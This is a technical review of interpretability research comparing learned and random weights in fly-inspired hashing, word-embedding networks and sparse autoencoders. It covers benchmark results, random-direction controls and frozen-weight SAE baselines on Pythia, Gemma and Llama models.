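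Ryali and colleagues also tested the opposite ablation, keeping the learning rule but dropping the competition among many units. This version has only k units and records whether each unit's score is positive or negative. With k = 4 it reached 29.8% on MNIST, above the random fly hash but far below BioHash. On the CIFAR-10 features it reached 26.6%, and the random fly hash beat it at every code length. Random weights with expansion and competition can therefore be better than learned weights without them, depending on the data.

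### Learned and random wiring at equal size

Li (2019), in *Modeling Winner-Take-All Competition in Sparse Binary Projections*, made a matched comparison of random and trained codes. Both had 2,000 units, the same k, and weights of zero or one, with each unit adding up a tenth of the inputs. They differed only in whether those inputs were selected at random or learned.

The training method alternates between two steps. The first hashes all the training items with the current wiring. The second adds up the items that activated each unit, subtracts k/2,000 of the sum of all items, and connects the unit to the inputs where the result is largest. A unit that often fires for sevens would then sample the pixels that sevens use more than other digits do. The steps repeat until the wiring stops improving.

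Li scored each code by the share of an item's 100 nearest neighbours in the original space that were also among its 100 nearest by code. The table includes a conventional hash with k dense random projections. Each ImageNet image is described by 1,000 counts of visual patterns.

| Data | k | k dense projections | Random fly hash | Learned wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 4 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.325 |
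| MNIST | 4 | 0.084 | 0.172 | 0.383 |
| SIFT | 4 | 0.076 | 0.159 | 0.228 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 0.050 | 0.106 | 0.186 |
| GloVe | 32 | 0.204 | 0.281 | 0.432 |
| MNIST | 32 | 0.477 | 0.516 | 0.521 |
| SIFT | 32 | 0.412 | 0.450 | 0.475 |
| ImageNet | 32 | 0.228 | 0.243 | 0.248 |

The random fly hash adds expansion and competition to the conventional hash, and the next column adds learning. With four active units, learning accounted for between 45% (SIFT) and 79% (GloVe) of the total improvement. With 32 active units, the total improvement had become small, and learning accounted for 10% of it on MNIST, 25% on ImageNet and 39% on SIFT. On those three datasets, the random code nearly matched the learned code. A likely reason is that the errors of single random units average out as more of them contribute to the tag.

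GloVe was the exception, with a large gap even at k = 32. Li also varied the word vectors from 100 to 1,000 dimensions while keeping 2,000 units. With 32 active units, the learned code preserved 1.5 times as many neighbours as the random one at 100 dimensions and 2.9 times as many at 1,000. The relative benefit of learning was therefore larger when the expansion was smaller, as in Asghari and colleagues' classification tests, but the absolute gain stayed between 0.12 and 0.16.

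It is hard to say how much an SAE would gain from learning, because Li's experiments always used 2,000 units and so can't show whether the gain depends on the number of active units or on their share of the total. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs activate 80 to 320 units per input, more than any code in Li's table, which suggests a small gain. But that is only 0.1% to 0.4% of the SAEs' units, equivalent to two to eight of Li's 2,000, where the gain was large.

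### Word codes from raw text

None of these tests measured what a single unit responds to. This is easier to check with text. In *Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?*, Liang, Ryali and colleagues (2021) trained a fly-like network, later known as FlyVec, directly on running text.

The network has a vocabulary of 20,000 words and an input with two entries per word. One half of the input marks the target word and the other half marks the words around it. For the three-word window "fly smells fruit", the target half has a one at "smells", the context half has ones at "fly" and "fruit", and the remaining 39,997 entries are zero. The network ignores word order within the window. Because the context is part of the input, the same word can get different codes in different sentences.

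These 40,000 inputs feed 400 Kenyon cells. The network therefore shrinks its input a hundredfold, and of the fly's two tricks it keeps only the competition. Training minimises

E = −Σ w·(v/p) / ‖w‖

where the sum runs over all windows of text, v is a window's input, w holds the weights of the cell with the highest score on it, and v/p divides each entry by the number of times that word occurs in the whole corpus. Apart from this division, the rule is the same as BioHash's.

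Because of the division by frequency, E is lowest for a given allocation of windows to cells when a cell's weight for a target word is proportional to the share of that word's occurrences on which the cell wins. A cell that wins 30% of the windows centred on "senator" and 1% of those centred on "the" gives "senator" thirty times the weight of "the", even though "the" is far more common. The words with the largest weights in a trained cell are therefore the ones that most reliably activate it, and a list of them is a fair summary of when it fires.

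Liang and colleagues reported that FlyVec performed comparably to existing methods on document classification and on word similarity, where a program tries to match people's ratings of how similar two words are. Those methods included GloVe and word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, FlyVec was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.2% for BERT, a transformer with about seven times as many weights, and 50% for guessing. FlyVec therefore picks up some context, but neither model did well on this test.

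### Reading the cells

To see what the cells had learned, Liang and colleagues fed in whole sentences and drew word clouds of the words with the largest weights in the most active cells. A sentence about entertainment shares rising after the premiere of a documentary on weapons of mass destruction activated cells whose top words concerned weapons, the stock market and the film industry. A person can name each of these topics from the weights alone, although the order in which the cells responded did not always match their relevance to the sentence.

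They did not draw the same pictures for cells with random weights, so we cannot tell what learning contributed to readability. They state that learned weights outperform random ones but give no table of scores. Their random-expansion baseline starts from finished GloVe or word2vec vectors, which already encode a great deal of learned information about words, so it does not show what random cells would do with raw text.

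The words with the largest weights in a randomly weighted cell would be a random selection from the vocabulary, so any common topic in a word cloud of its weights would be a coincidence. The topics in the trained cells must therefore come from training. But a person can also interpret a cell from the texts that activate it, as AutoInterp does, and a random cell might seem more interpretable by that method than its weights suggest.

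Preissner and Herbelot (2020) built word representations from a fly network with random connections in *Biodiversity in NLP*. Ceron, Truong and Herbelot (2022) then used random cells to classify documents in *Algorithmic Diversity and Tiny Models*. Their input was a count for each of 10,000 words or word fragments, and an automatic search chose the settings, with a limit of 15,000 cells. The random code reached an accuracy of 0.92 on Wikipedia pages in 15 categories and 0.91 on news articles in four. The best classifier connected each cell to only two words on all six of their datasets, and turned off the competition between cells on five. Ceron and colleagues observe that the algorithm had gone back to using single words.

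A random cell with two words as inputs would probably do well on an AutoInterp test. Every text that activates it contains one of those words, so a description that names both predicts its activations almost perfectly. The cell is readable without any learning because each of its inputs stands for a word. The entries of a language model's residual stream don't stand for words, so word clouds from text networks are weak evidence about what random units would look like inside a language model.

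Random cells did perform poorly when there were few of them. With 128 cells, accuracy on the Wikipedia pages was 0.54, but it rose to 0.86 when Ceron and colleagues first compressed the word counts with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. As with the CIFAR-10 features, random weights were far more effective when applied to a better, learned input.

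### Comply and word order

*Comply* (Figueroa, Westerhoff and colleagues, 2025) extends FlyVec to whole sentences. It represents each word's position as an angle, so the four words of "Fly high, fly free" are at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Each weight is a complex number. Its length is how strongly the cell is tied to a word, and its angle reflects where in the sentence that word tends to appear. A cell's score combines the lengths of its weights for the words present with the differences between those words' position angles and the angles of the weights. Dropping the separate target half of the input keeps the number of parameters the same as in FlyVec.

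Comply scored higher than FlyVec on 11 of 13 tests of sentence and word meaning, with a median gain of about 10 points. It also scored higher than BERT on eight. BERT was at a disadvantage in most of these tests because Figueroa and colleagues averaged its word vectors and had not trained it to compare sentences.

The angles make short phrases visible in a cell's weights, where FlyVec shows only an unordered list of words. Figueroa and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence from the FlyVec study, "Senate majority leader discussed the issue with the members of the committee". In the cell that responded most strongly, they found "house representative", "senate bill" and "plays major role", and they consider all three relevant to the sentence. The first two share a topic, but "plays major role" could appear in writing about almost anything, and the cell looks more like a store of overlapping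 phrases than a detector for one concept.

Comply's average score peaked at a code length of roughly 150 active cells out of 400, or about 38%, far above the fly's 5%. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that the network spreads each memorised sequence over several cells. If so, a single cell's label, even one that is easy to read, describes only part of how a sequence is stored.

They published this reading for one cell and one sentence, and did not test complex random weights for readability or scores. Their closest experiment used a toy network of four cells, trained on the digits 1 to 9 in forward and reverse order. Two cells each memorised one of the sequences. The other two never won and kept their random starting weights. They expect the same problem in larger networks, where many cells may never learn anything.

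## Random directions and random networks as earlier controls

The studies of FlyVec and Comply did not include randomly weighted cells for comparison with the trained ones. Researchers have made such comparisons in other neural networks since 2013, in two ways. Some read a trained network's activations along random directions to test whether the choice of directions matters. Others trained SAEs on networks with random weights to test whether an interpretable unit is evidence that the network has learned anything.

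### Random directions that look meaningful

Computer vision researchers often named a neuron after the images that activated it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether this method reveals anything special about neurons. A neuron's activation is the dot product of the layer's activation vector with a direction that has a one in the neuron's position and zeros elsewhere. They replaced that direction with a random one and again collected the held-out images with the largest dot products.

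Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that had the largest activations along random directions. They did this in a network that reads handwritten digits and in AlexNet, which classifies photographs. In both, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. In the digit network, one neuron apparently responded to a diagonal straight stroke, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. The researchers suggested that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in single neurons.

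They judged the images by eye, without scores or independent raters. Their descriptions could join two features with "or", which makes it easy to describe almost any row of digits. For example, they described one neuron as "sensitive to upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one.

### Rotating the neurons

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human eye with a count. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures, objects and parts of objects, mostly pixel by pixel. A program assigned the colour labels, and the rest came from existing labelled datasets. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% for the whole dataset. They then compared the marked regions with the regions labelled for each concept:

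IoU = area in both / area in either

A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

The threshold is low enough that if a concept covers 1% of the image area and a unit marks 0.5%, the unit passes once about 12% of its marked area falls on the concept. Chance alone would give 1%. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which Bau and colleagues used for their main test, human raters approved 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by other people.

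Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a 256-unit layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, replacing each neuron with a random mixture of all 256. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts than the original, and partial rotations reduced the count by less.

Rotation destroys no information, since the next layer can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked that rotation doesn't hinder learning in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method. They retrained the layers above the rotated one and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without rotation. Separability was therefore nearly the same, even though the units had become much less selective. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two other trained AlexNets, and the number of detected concepts dropped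 in both.

The rotated layer still detected a fifth as many concepts as the original. This is more than one might expect, because a neuron's closest match among 256 random directions in 256 dimensions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.18. So a unit can pass this test without being close to any of the network's original neurons.

Selectivity can also fall when no one deliberately rotates the layer. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training. Its accuracy was slightly higher than usual, but it detected considerably fewer concepts. They suspect that the rescaling lets the network easily rotate its axes as it learns.

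### Why the two image studies disagree

Szegedy and colleagues looked at only the few images with the highest activations along each direction. Bau and colleagues scored each unit on the whole dataset, and their ratio also penalises a unit for every labelled region it misses. A small calculation shows how a random direction can do well on the first test and poorly on the second.

Suppose a network separates ten equally common classes, so that images of one class have similar activation vectors. Along a random direction, the class averages are scattered like ten draws from a standard normal distribution, typically at 1.54, 1.00, 0.66 and so on, down to −1.54. If individual images vary around their class average with a standard deviation of 0.25, about 75 out of 10,000 images score above 1.9, and more than 99% of those belong to the class with the highest average. The ten highest-scoring images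 would make the direction look like a clean detector of that class, even though the class makes up only a fifth of the images with positive scores.

The digit experiment fits this picture, since the top images for one of Szegedy and colleagues' random directions were nearly all fives and those for another were nearly all twos. Zhou and colleagues also found cases of this in the rotated AlexNet. The top images for one random mixture seemed to be a highly consistent set of heads, but across the dataset the mixture overlapped less with labelled heads than the best single neuron did.

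Even a good unit is less selective when it fires weakly. Bricken and colleagues describe an SAE unit for Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in their training text. When the unit is barely active, 25% of the tokens are Arabic, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5. Because a unit's top examples make it look more selective than it is, they had an annotator rate units at evenly spaced levels of activation, without knowing which were neurons and which came from the SAE. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median SAE unit scored 12, where a score above 8 meant that a unit was quite interpretable.

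Network Dissection is only a partial test of this kind, because it ignores all but the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. It still shows that the neurons of this AlexNet layer are better places to look for concepts than random mixtures of them. This result may not hold for a language model's residual stream, because AlexNet applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status that entries of the residual stream mostly lack.

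### Learned directions against random ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to language models and added learned directions. They mainly studied the residual streams of two small, open Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. In each layer, they tested 150 units from an SAE with twice as many units as the stream has dimensions. They compared these with single entries of the activation vector, random directions, principal components, and directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for those along which the activations' distribution is least like a bell curve.

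Their interpretability score came from an older procedure than the AutoInterp test described earlier.

1. Measure a unit's activation on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and pick the 20 with the highest activation.
2. Show five of these to GPT-4 and ask for a description of what the unit responds to.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ask it to predict the unit's activation on every token of five more top fragments and five random ones.
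4. Take the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The first five units of one SAE scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The unit that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W and words beginning with it, and the one that scored −0.11 supposedly responded to "actions performed by a subject or object".

On average, SAE units scored far higher than all the alternatives in the early layers. The lead shrank with depth, and ICA did about as well in layer 4, while the SAE was barely ahead in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that units in later layers may be more complex, and that their effect on the model's output, which GPT-4 was not given, may explain them better than the input text. Single entries of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected in a space without a privileged basis.

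Mixing top and random fragments makes the test easier. For example, a unit's activation might average 6 in its top fragments and 1 in random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. A description that only distinguishes the two groups, with the same prediction for every token in a group, would reach a correlation of 0.78 without explaining why the unit fires on one word and not the next. When Cunningham and colleagues scored random fragments alone, every method did much worse, but the SAE units still scored highest, most clearly in the early layers. That version of the test disadvantages rare units, since five random fragments will seldom contain a strong activation.

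The comparison also gave the SAE an advantage in sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues only set the negative scores of random directions to zero, which leaves a direction active about half the time if its scores are symmetric around zero. SAE units fire much less often. In a separate check, the researchers found that the SAE's ability to ignore weak scores did not account for its lead. But they did not keep only the highest-scoring random directions for each input, as a fly hash does. The experiment therefore shows that learned directions beat random ones, but not by how much they would beat a random code of equal sparsity.

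Expansion contributed little to these scores. SAEs with fewer units than the stream has dimensions had units about as interpretable as those of larger SAEs. In the search and classification experiments, by contrast, adding units was the main way to improve a random code. A larger SAE still reconstructs the activation vector more accurately, so it makes more of the vector interpretable in total.

Cunningham and colleagues also found a weak correlation (around 0.2) between a unit's interpretability and how lopsided or heavy-tailed its activations were. A random direction picks up a little of every feature present, and because its activations are sums of many small contributions, they tend towards a bell curve, whereas a direction that isolates one rare feature is near zero most of the time and occasionally very high. ICA searches for activations that don't follow a bell curve, which would explain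 why it was the best of the alternatives.

### Training an SAE on a shuffled network

An SAE can beat random directions without revealing what the network has learned. Activations depend on the text as well as the weights, so an interpretable unit might reflect a pattern that was already in the text.

Bricken and colleagues tested this on their one-layer language model. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, keeping the same numbers but destroying their arrangement, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's units responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for them. They concluded that training gives a network's activations a richer structure than the text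 alone would.

They based this conclusion on inspecting the units and published no scores for the shuffled model. They also made an argument that doesn't need a random network. An SAE is trained on the activations but not on what later parts of the network do with them, so any match between a unit's meaning and its effect on the output has to come from the network. They gave Anthropic's model Claude each unit's description and asked which tokens the unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for SAE units and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

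### Five versions of the same transformer

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, repeated the random-network test on a larger scale and with standard scores. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on five versions of each model.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
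|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Randomised except embeddings | learned | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Fully randomised | random, with the learned mean and variance | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Noise control | a new random vector at every occurrence | learned |

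In the three versions with random weights, a token still has the same vector every time it occurs. The noise control removes that consistency, so even a trained network receives no usable information about the text.

The SAEs used TopK with 32 active units and an expansion factor of 64, and were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Heap and colleagues covered every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. They drew 100 random units from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and judge the descriptions. Their main test was fuzzing, the finer variant of AutoInterp, which uses marked tokens. They reported the results as AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. They also ran detection, the variant that uses whole texts.

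With both variants, trained and random models scored similarly at every size, while the noise control stayed at chance. In several of the smaller models, scores fell with depth in both the trained and random versions. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models, and often far lower for the noise control. Heap and colleagues did not compare how the SAE's reconstruction affected the models' predictions, a common measure, because a random model predicts badly with or without an SAE.

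They repeated parts of the experiment with ten times as much training text, with expansion factors from 16 to 128, and with five random seeds for the smallest model, and found the same pattern. They also trained deliberately small SAEs, with an expansion factor of 2 and four active units, on the model with one billion parameters. These SAEs explained clearly less variance, but their AutoInterp scores remained close to those of the full-sized SAEs, which shows a further weakness of AutoInterp.

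Heap and colleagues first took their results to mean that SAEs may offer limited insight into what a network computes. In a revised version, they draw a conclusion only about the scores. They argue that a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found something the network learned, and that similar averages for trained and random networks don't show that SAEs fail to find such things.

### The measure that separated them

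Heap and colleagues suspected that the random models produced simpler units, and looked for a number that would show it. For each unit, they took the texts that activate it most and calculated the share p of its total activation that falls on each token. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p log p

It is zero if the unit responds to only one token and grows as the activation spreads over more of the vocabulary.

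Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but generally stayed low in the randomised ones, so their units continued to respond to one or a few tokens even in deep layers. Heap and colleagues published randomly chosen units from the largest model, and those from layers 12 and 16 illustrate the difference between the trained model and the randomised version that keeps its learned embeddings.

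| Network | Layer | What the example texts share | Entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 12 | parts of file paths | 0.443 | 0.839 |
| Trained | 12 | Spanish prepositions | 0.164 | 0.967 |
| Trained | 16 | house numbers in European addresses | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained | 16 | funerals | 0.544 | 0.867 |
| Randomised | 12 | the word "hand" | 0.030 | 0.917 |
| Randomised | 12 | the word ending "unted" | 0.025 | 0.926 |
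| Randomised | 16 | the word "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Randomised | 16 | the word "blind" | 0.151 | 0.665 |

The two groups have similar average fuzzing scores, 0.91 and 0.87, but their average entropies are 0.39 and 0.05. Eight units are far too few for an estimate, though they are consistent with the overall pattern.

The descriptions behind these scores also show that a wrong description of a simple unit, or an incomplete description of a complex one, can do well on the fuzzing test. The description of the "hand" unit refers to body parts and objects held in the hand, but three of its five example texts contain the phrase "on the other hand". A judge who sees "hand" marked will accept the description anyway. The description of the trained unit for house numbers refers to numbers used as identifiers or counters in formal documents. It scored 0.957 without mentioning addresses, which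 are the most interesting thing about the unit.

Entropy alone doesn't measure meaning. The noise control also had high entropy, because its units fired on unrelated tokens. Its 16 published units had entropies between 0.45 and 0.65, as high as many units of the trained model, but their fuzzing scores were between 0.39 and 0.57. The trained model differed in having some units that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, whereas in the randomised models a unit's score tended to fall as its entropy rose.

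The combination doesn't help in the earliest layers, where trained units also respond mostly to single tokens. The two published units from layer 0 of the trained model have entropies of 0.009 and 0.050. Entropy also doesn't distinguish units that respond to a token anywhere from units that respond to it only in one kind of context. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred units in a single SAE that respond mainly to "the", each in a different setting, such as mathematical prose. Each would have an entropy near zero even though it depends on the surrounding text. Heap and colleagues also calculated entropy from top examples only, so it may not reflect what else a unit responds to at lower activations. They present entropy as a proof of concept and don't claim it directly measures how abstract a unit is.

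### How sparse structure survives random weights

Heap and colleagues propose that the sparse structure was in the text before the network processed it. Under the superposition hypothesis, the input vector x is a sum of feature directions f, each multiplied by a number a that is usually zero. Multiplying x by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + … + aₘ(Wfₘ)

The directions have changed, but the a's are the same, and nearly all of them are still zero. We can therefore train an SAE on Wx to find the new directions, just as we would have trained one on x to find the old ones. This argument does not require W to be trained.

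Text enters a language model in extremely sparse form, because each position starts with the embedding of one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. An SAE with an expansion factor of 64 on Pythia-410M has 65,536 units, more than enough to give every token its own. This would explain why Bricken's and Heap's groups both found single-token units in random networks. It also explains why the noise control failed, since no direction in that control corresponds to a given token for more than one occurrence.

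Heap and colleagues used artificial data to examine what a transformer's nonlinear steps might do. They placed 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed the resulting vectors through a small random network with a ReLU. As a control, they did the same with Gaussian noise of equal mean and variance. Before the vectors passed through the network, SAEs needed far fewer active units for the sparse data than for the noise to reach the same explained variance. Afterward, the difference was much smaller because the noise had become easier to represent sparsely.

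Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve what is in their input. Similarly, both GloVe word vectors and matching noise became easier to represent after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect dominates in a random transformer. Either way, being able to rebuild activations from a few units is weak evidence that the network has learned the corresponding features.

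### Randomising the reader or the thing read

The random-direction control keeps the trained network but replaces the reader with random directions, while the random-transformer control uses a fully trained reader on a random network. Good scores on one don't imply good scores on the other.

Heap and colleagues' SAEs had to learn the direction that a random transformer assigned to each token. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even the closest of many thousand random units would be nearly perpendicular to a given token's direction. An untrained SAE might therefore do badly on the same random transformer, and Heap and colleagues' results are not evidence that it would do well on a trained one.

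The reverse inference also fails. If random directions in a trained network scored as well as SAE units, the SAE's training would have added little to the score, but the network's training could still have been essential to it. That training might have grouped the network's activations so clearly that almost any direction picked out a recognisable group, as in the calculation with ten classes.

To measure what an SAE's own training contributes, researchers have to keep the trained network and randomise the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues do this by freezing parts of the SAE at random values. Others compare an untrained SAE's units with human annotations, so they don't rely on descriptions written by a language model.

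## Sparse autoencoders with frozen random weights

SAE researchers often take good reconstruction as a sign that an SAE has found a network's real features. They reason that with only a few units active per input, any unit pointing in the wrong direction would make the reconstruction worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this first on artificial vectors whose features they had chosen. They then used language models to compare ordinary SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting values.

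### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each vector by adding about 20 of them, with coefficients near 1. In the simpler version, every feature appeared in 0.625% of the vectors. In the other, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000, which imitates the long tail of rare features in real networks.

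They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on these vectors. The Matryoshka SAE was a version of BatchTopK whose first units also had to reconstruct the input on their own. All had 3,200 units and an L0 of 20, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one decoder column had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. When the frequencies were unequal, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

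SAEs with the same explained variance can therefore recover very different shares of the features. But the figure of 7% to 9% counts rare and common features equally, which makes it sound worse than it is. If the recovered features were the most common ones, they would account for 50% to 59% of all feature occurrences in the data, and TopK's 43% would account for 99%. An SAE that learns only the common features still learns much of what it needs for reconstruction.

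This can't explain the result with equal frequencies, where three features can't account for two thirds of the variance. The likely reason for that result is that an SAE can reconstruct well without the true directions. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector, so it accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. Suppose a program finds the best direction, subtracts that part, and repeats the process on the remainder until it has used 20 directions. If each remainder behaves like a new random vector, 0.88²⁰ of the squared length is left, or about 8%. So even 3,200 directions unrelated to the true features could explain around 90% of the variance if chosen well. An SAE does less well because its encoder picks all 20 units at once.

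The artificial data may also be harder than real activations. Suppose an encoder had every true direction as one of its rows. A feature that is present would score about 1. An absent one would pick up interference from the 20 present features, with a standard deviation of √(20/100), or 0.45. About 40 absent features would score above 1, twice as many as are present. For Gemma-2-2B, with 160 of 73,728 features active in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.26, and only about five absent features would score above 1. The three SAEs that failed on the artificial data may therefore do better on a language model.

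Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with more structured relations among the features. TopK again recovered the true features best. With 20 active units, the average cosine between a true feature and the nearest decoder column was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The order was the same for explained variance, which ranged from 0.90 for TopK to 0.77 for Matryoshka. Reconstruction on this benchmark was therefore a fair guide to which SAEs recovered the features better, but it was a poor measure of how much each one recovered.

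### Freezing one part at a time

Nobody can count recovered features in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made three handicapped SAEs to compare with normal ones.

| Baseline | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | trained | random and fixed |
| Soft-frozen decoder | trained | trained, but each column must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start |
| Frozen encoder | random and fixed, apart from the threshold for firing | trained |

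They trained all of these on the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The expansion factor was always 32, which gives 131,072 units on Llama. Training one SAE on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on one GPU.

Only the frozen encoder resembles the fly's scheme. Its units fire according to random projections and a competition or threshold, and training can change only how easily they fire and how the decoder uses their activity. With a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, training still shapes the encoder and so determines which inputs activate each unit. AutoInterp and sparse probing scores depend only on when units fire, so a good score for a frozen decoder on either test is not evidence that units with random encoder weights are interpretable.

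### Three headline scores from two baselines

According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on AutoInterp (0.87 against 0.90), one-unit sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each comparison uses the baseline that did best on that measure, which was the soft-frozen decoder for AutoInterp and editing and the frozen decoder for probing. The table shows each baseline's scores on the other measures, for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160.

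| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline performs about as well as the trained SAE on every task. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but scores 0.06 lower on one-unit probing, while the frozen decoder comes close on probing but scores 0.17 lower on editing.

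The frozen decoder's weights also depend partly on the data. Korznikov and colleagues tried two ways of drawing random weights, one uniform over all directions and one that favours the directions in which the model's activations vary most. The table uses the second for the frozen decoder because it worked better there. With uniform directions, the frozen decoder's explained variance fell to 0.430 and its one-unit probing score to 0.669.

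The frozen encoder with uniform weights does worse than the trained SAE on every measure. It leaves 52% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained SAE. Its one-unit probing score is no better than the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from raw entries of the activation vector at the same layer. On editing, where making no edit scores 0.5, its improvement over that baseline is about 64% of the trained SAE's.

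On AutoInterp, about 30% of the frozen encoder's units scored above 0.7. The encoder's units are nearly perpendicular to any given concept, but they can still score well by responding to whatever dominates the network's activations, because AutoInterp doesn't fix the concept in advance.

Korznikov and colleagues also read the texts that activate the highest-scoring units of the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder. Their published examples include units for words that express kindness, for deadlines and future events, and for the names of sports teams. These are the best of 200 randomly chosen units per SAE, so they show that a partly random SAE can have such units but not how common they are.

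The choice of random weights matters even more for an encoder. When the random weights favoured high-variance directions, the frozen encoder's explained variance at layer 12 fell to 0.112 and its editing score to 0.400, which is worse than doing nothing. Many units were probably measuring nearly the same few directions. The type of SAE also matters. With JumpReLU and uniform weights, the frozen encoder explained 0.609 of the variance instead of 0.475, perhaps because JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each unit.

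The trained SAE's lead grew when the probe could use five units instead of one, from 0.08 to 0.12 over the frozen encoder and from 0.06 to 0.13 over the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that learned units complement one another better. One unit can do well by chance on a one-unit probe, but using five helps only if they carry different information about the same concept.

Across the two Gemma layers and the Llama layer, with both BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the frozen encoder scored 0.05 to 0.12 lower than the trained SAEs on one-unit probing. Its explained variance ranged from 0.42 to 0.61, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the trained SAEs. These gaps are the best available estimate of how much learned firing patterns add over random ones when the rest of the SAE stays the same.

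### Measures with little room to differ

The editing results at the other two layers are only weak evidence of parity, because even the trained SAEs scored barely above 0.5, the score for an edit that does nothing. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, the trained SAEs reached 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52.

An editing score near that of a trained SAE is very weak evidence that a frozen baseline works, because a collapsed SAE can score almost as well. On Llama, the frozen decoder with JumpReLU and weights drawn from the directions of high variance collapsed in training. It explained 0.000 of the variance, and its probing scores were exactly 0.500 with both one and five units, which is chance level. It still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained JumpReLU SAE. Of the three layers tested, layer 12 of Gemma is the only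 one where the editing comparison deserves much weight.

Korznikov and colleagues trained each variant from three random seeds and compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts. They made 30 comparisons per measure, counting both ways of drawing the weights. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on one-unit probing and in 20 on editing. The uniform frozen encoder was significantly worse in five of six settings on both probing and editing. The soft-frozen decoder was significantly worse in two of six on probing and in none on editing. They ran AutoInterp only once per SAE, so they did not test its scores for significance.

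With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two encoders perform equally well. On Llama, the BatchTopK frozen encoder scored 0.713 on one-unit probing and the trained SAE scored 0.766. The difference of 0.053 was not significant because the trained SAE's scores had a standard deviation of 0.039 between seeds. On the same model, the frozen encoder's deficit of 0.04 on editing was significant, but the collapsed decoder shows that a difference of that size means little on the editing test.

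### How far a soft-frozen decoder can move

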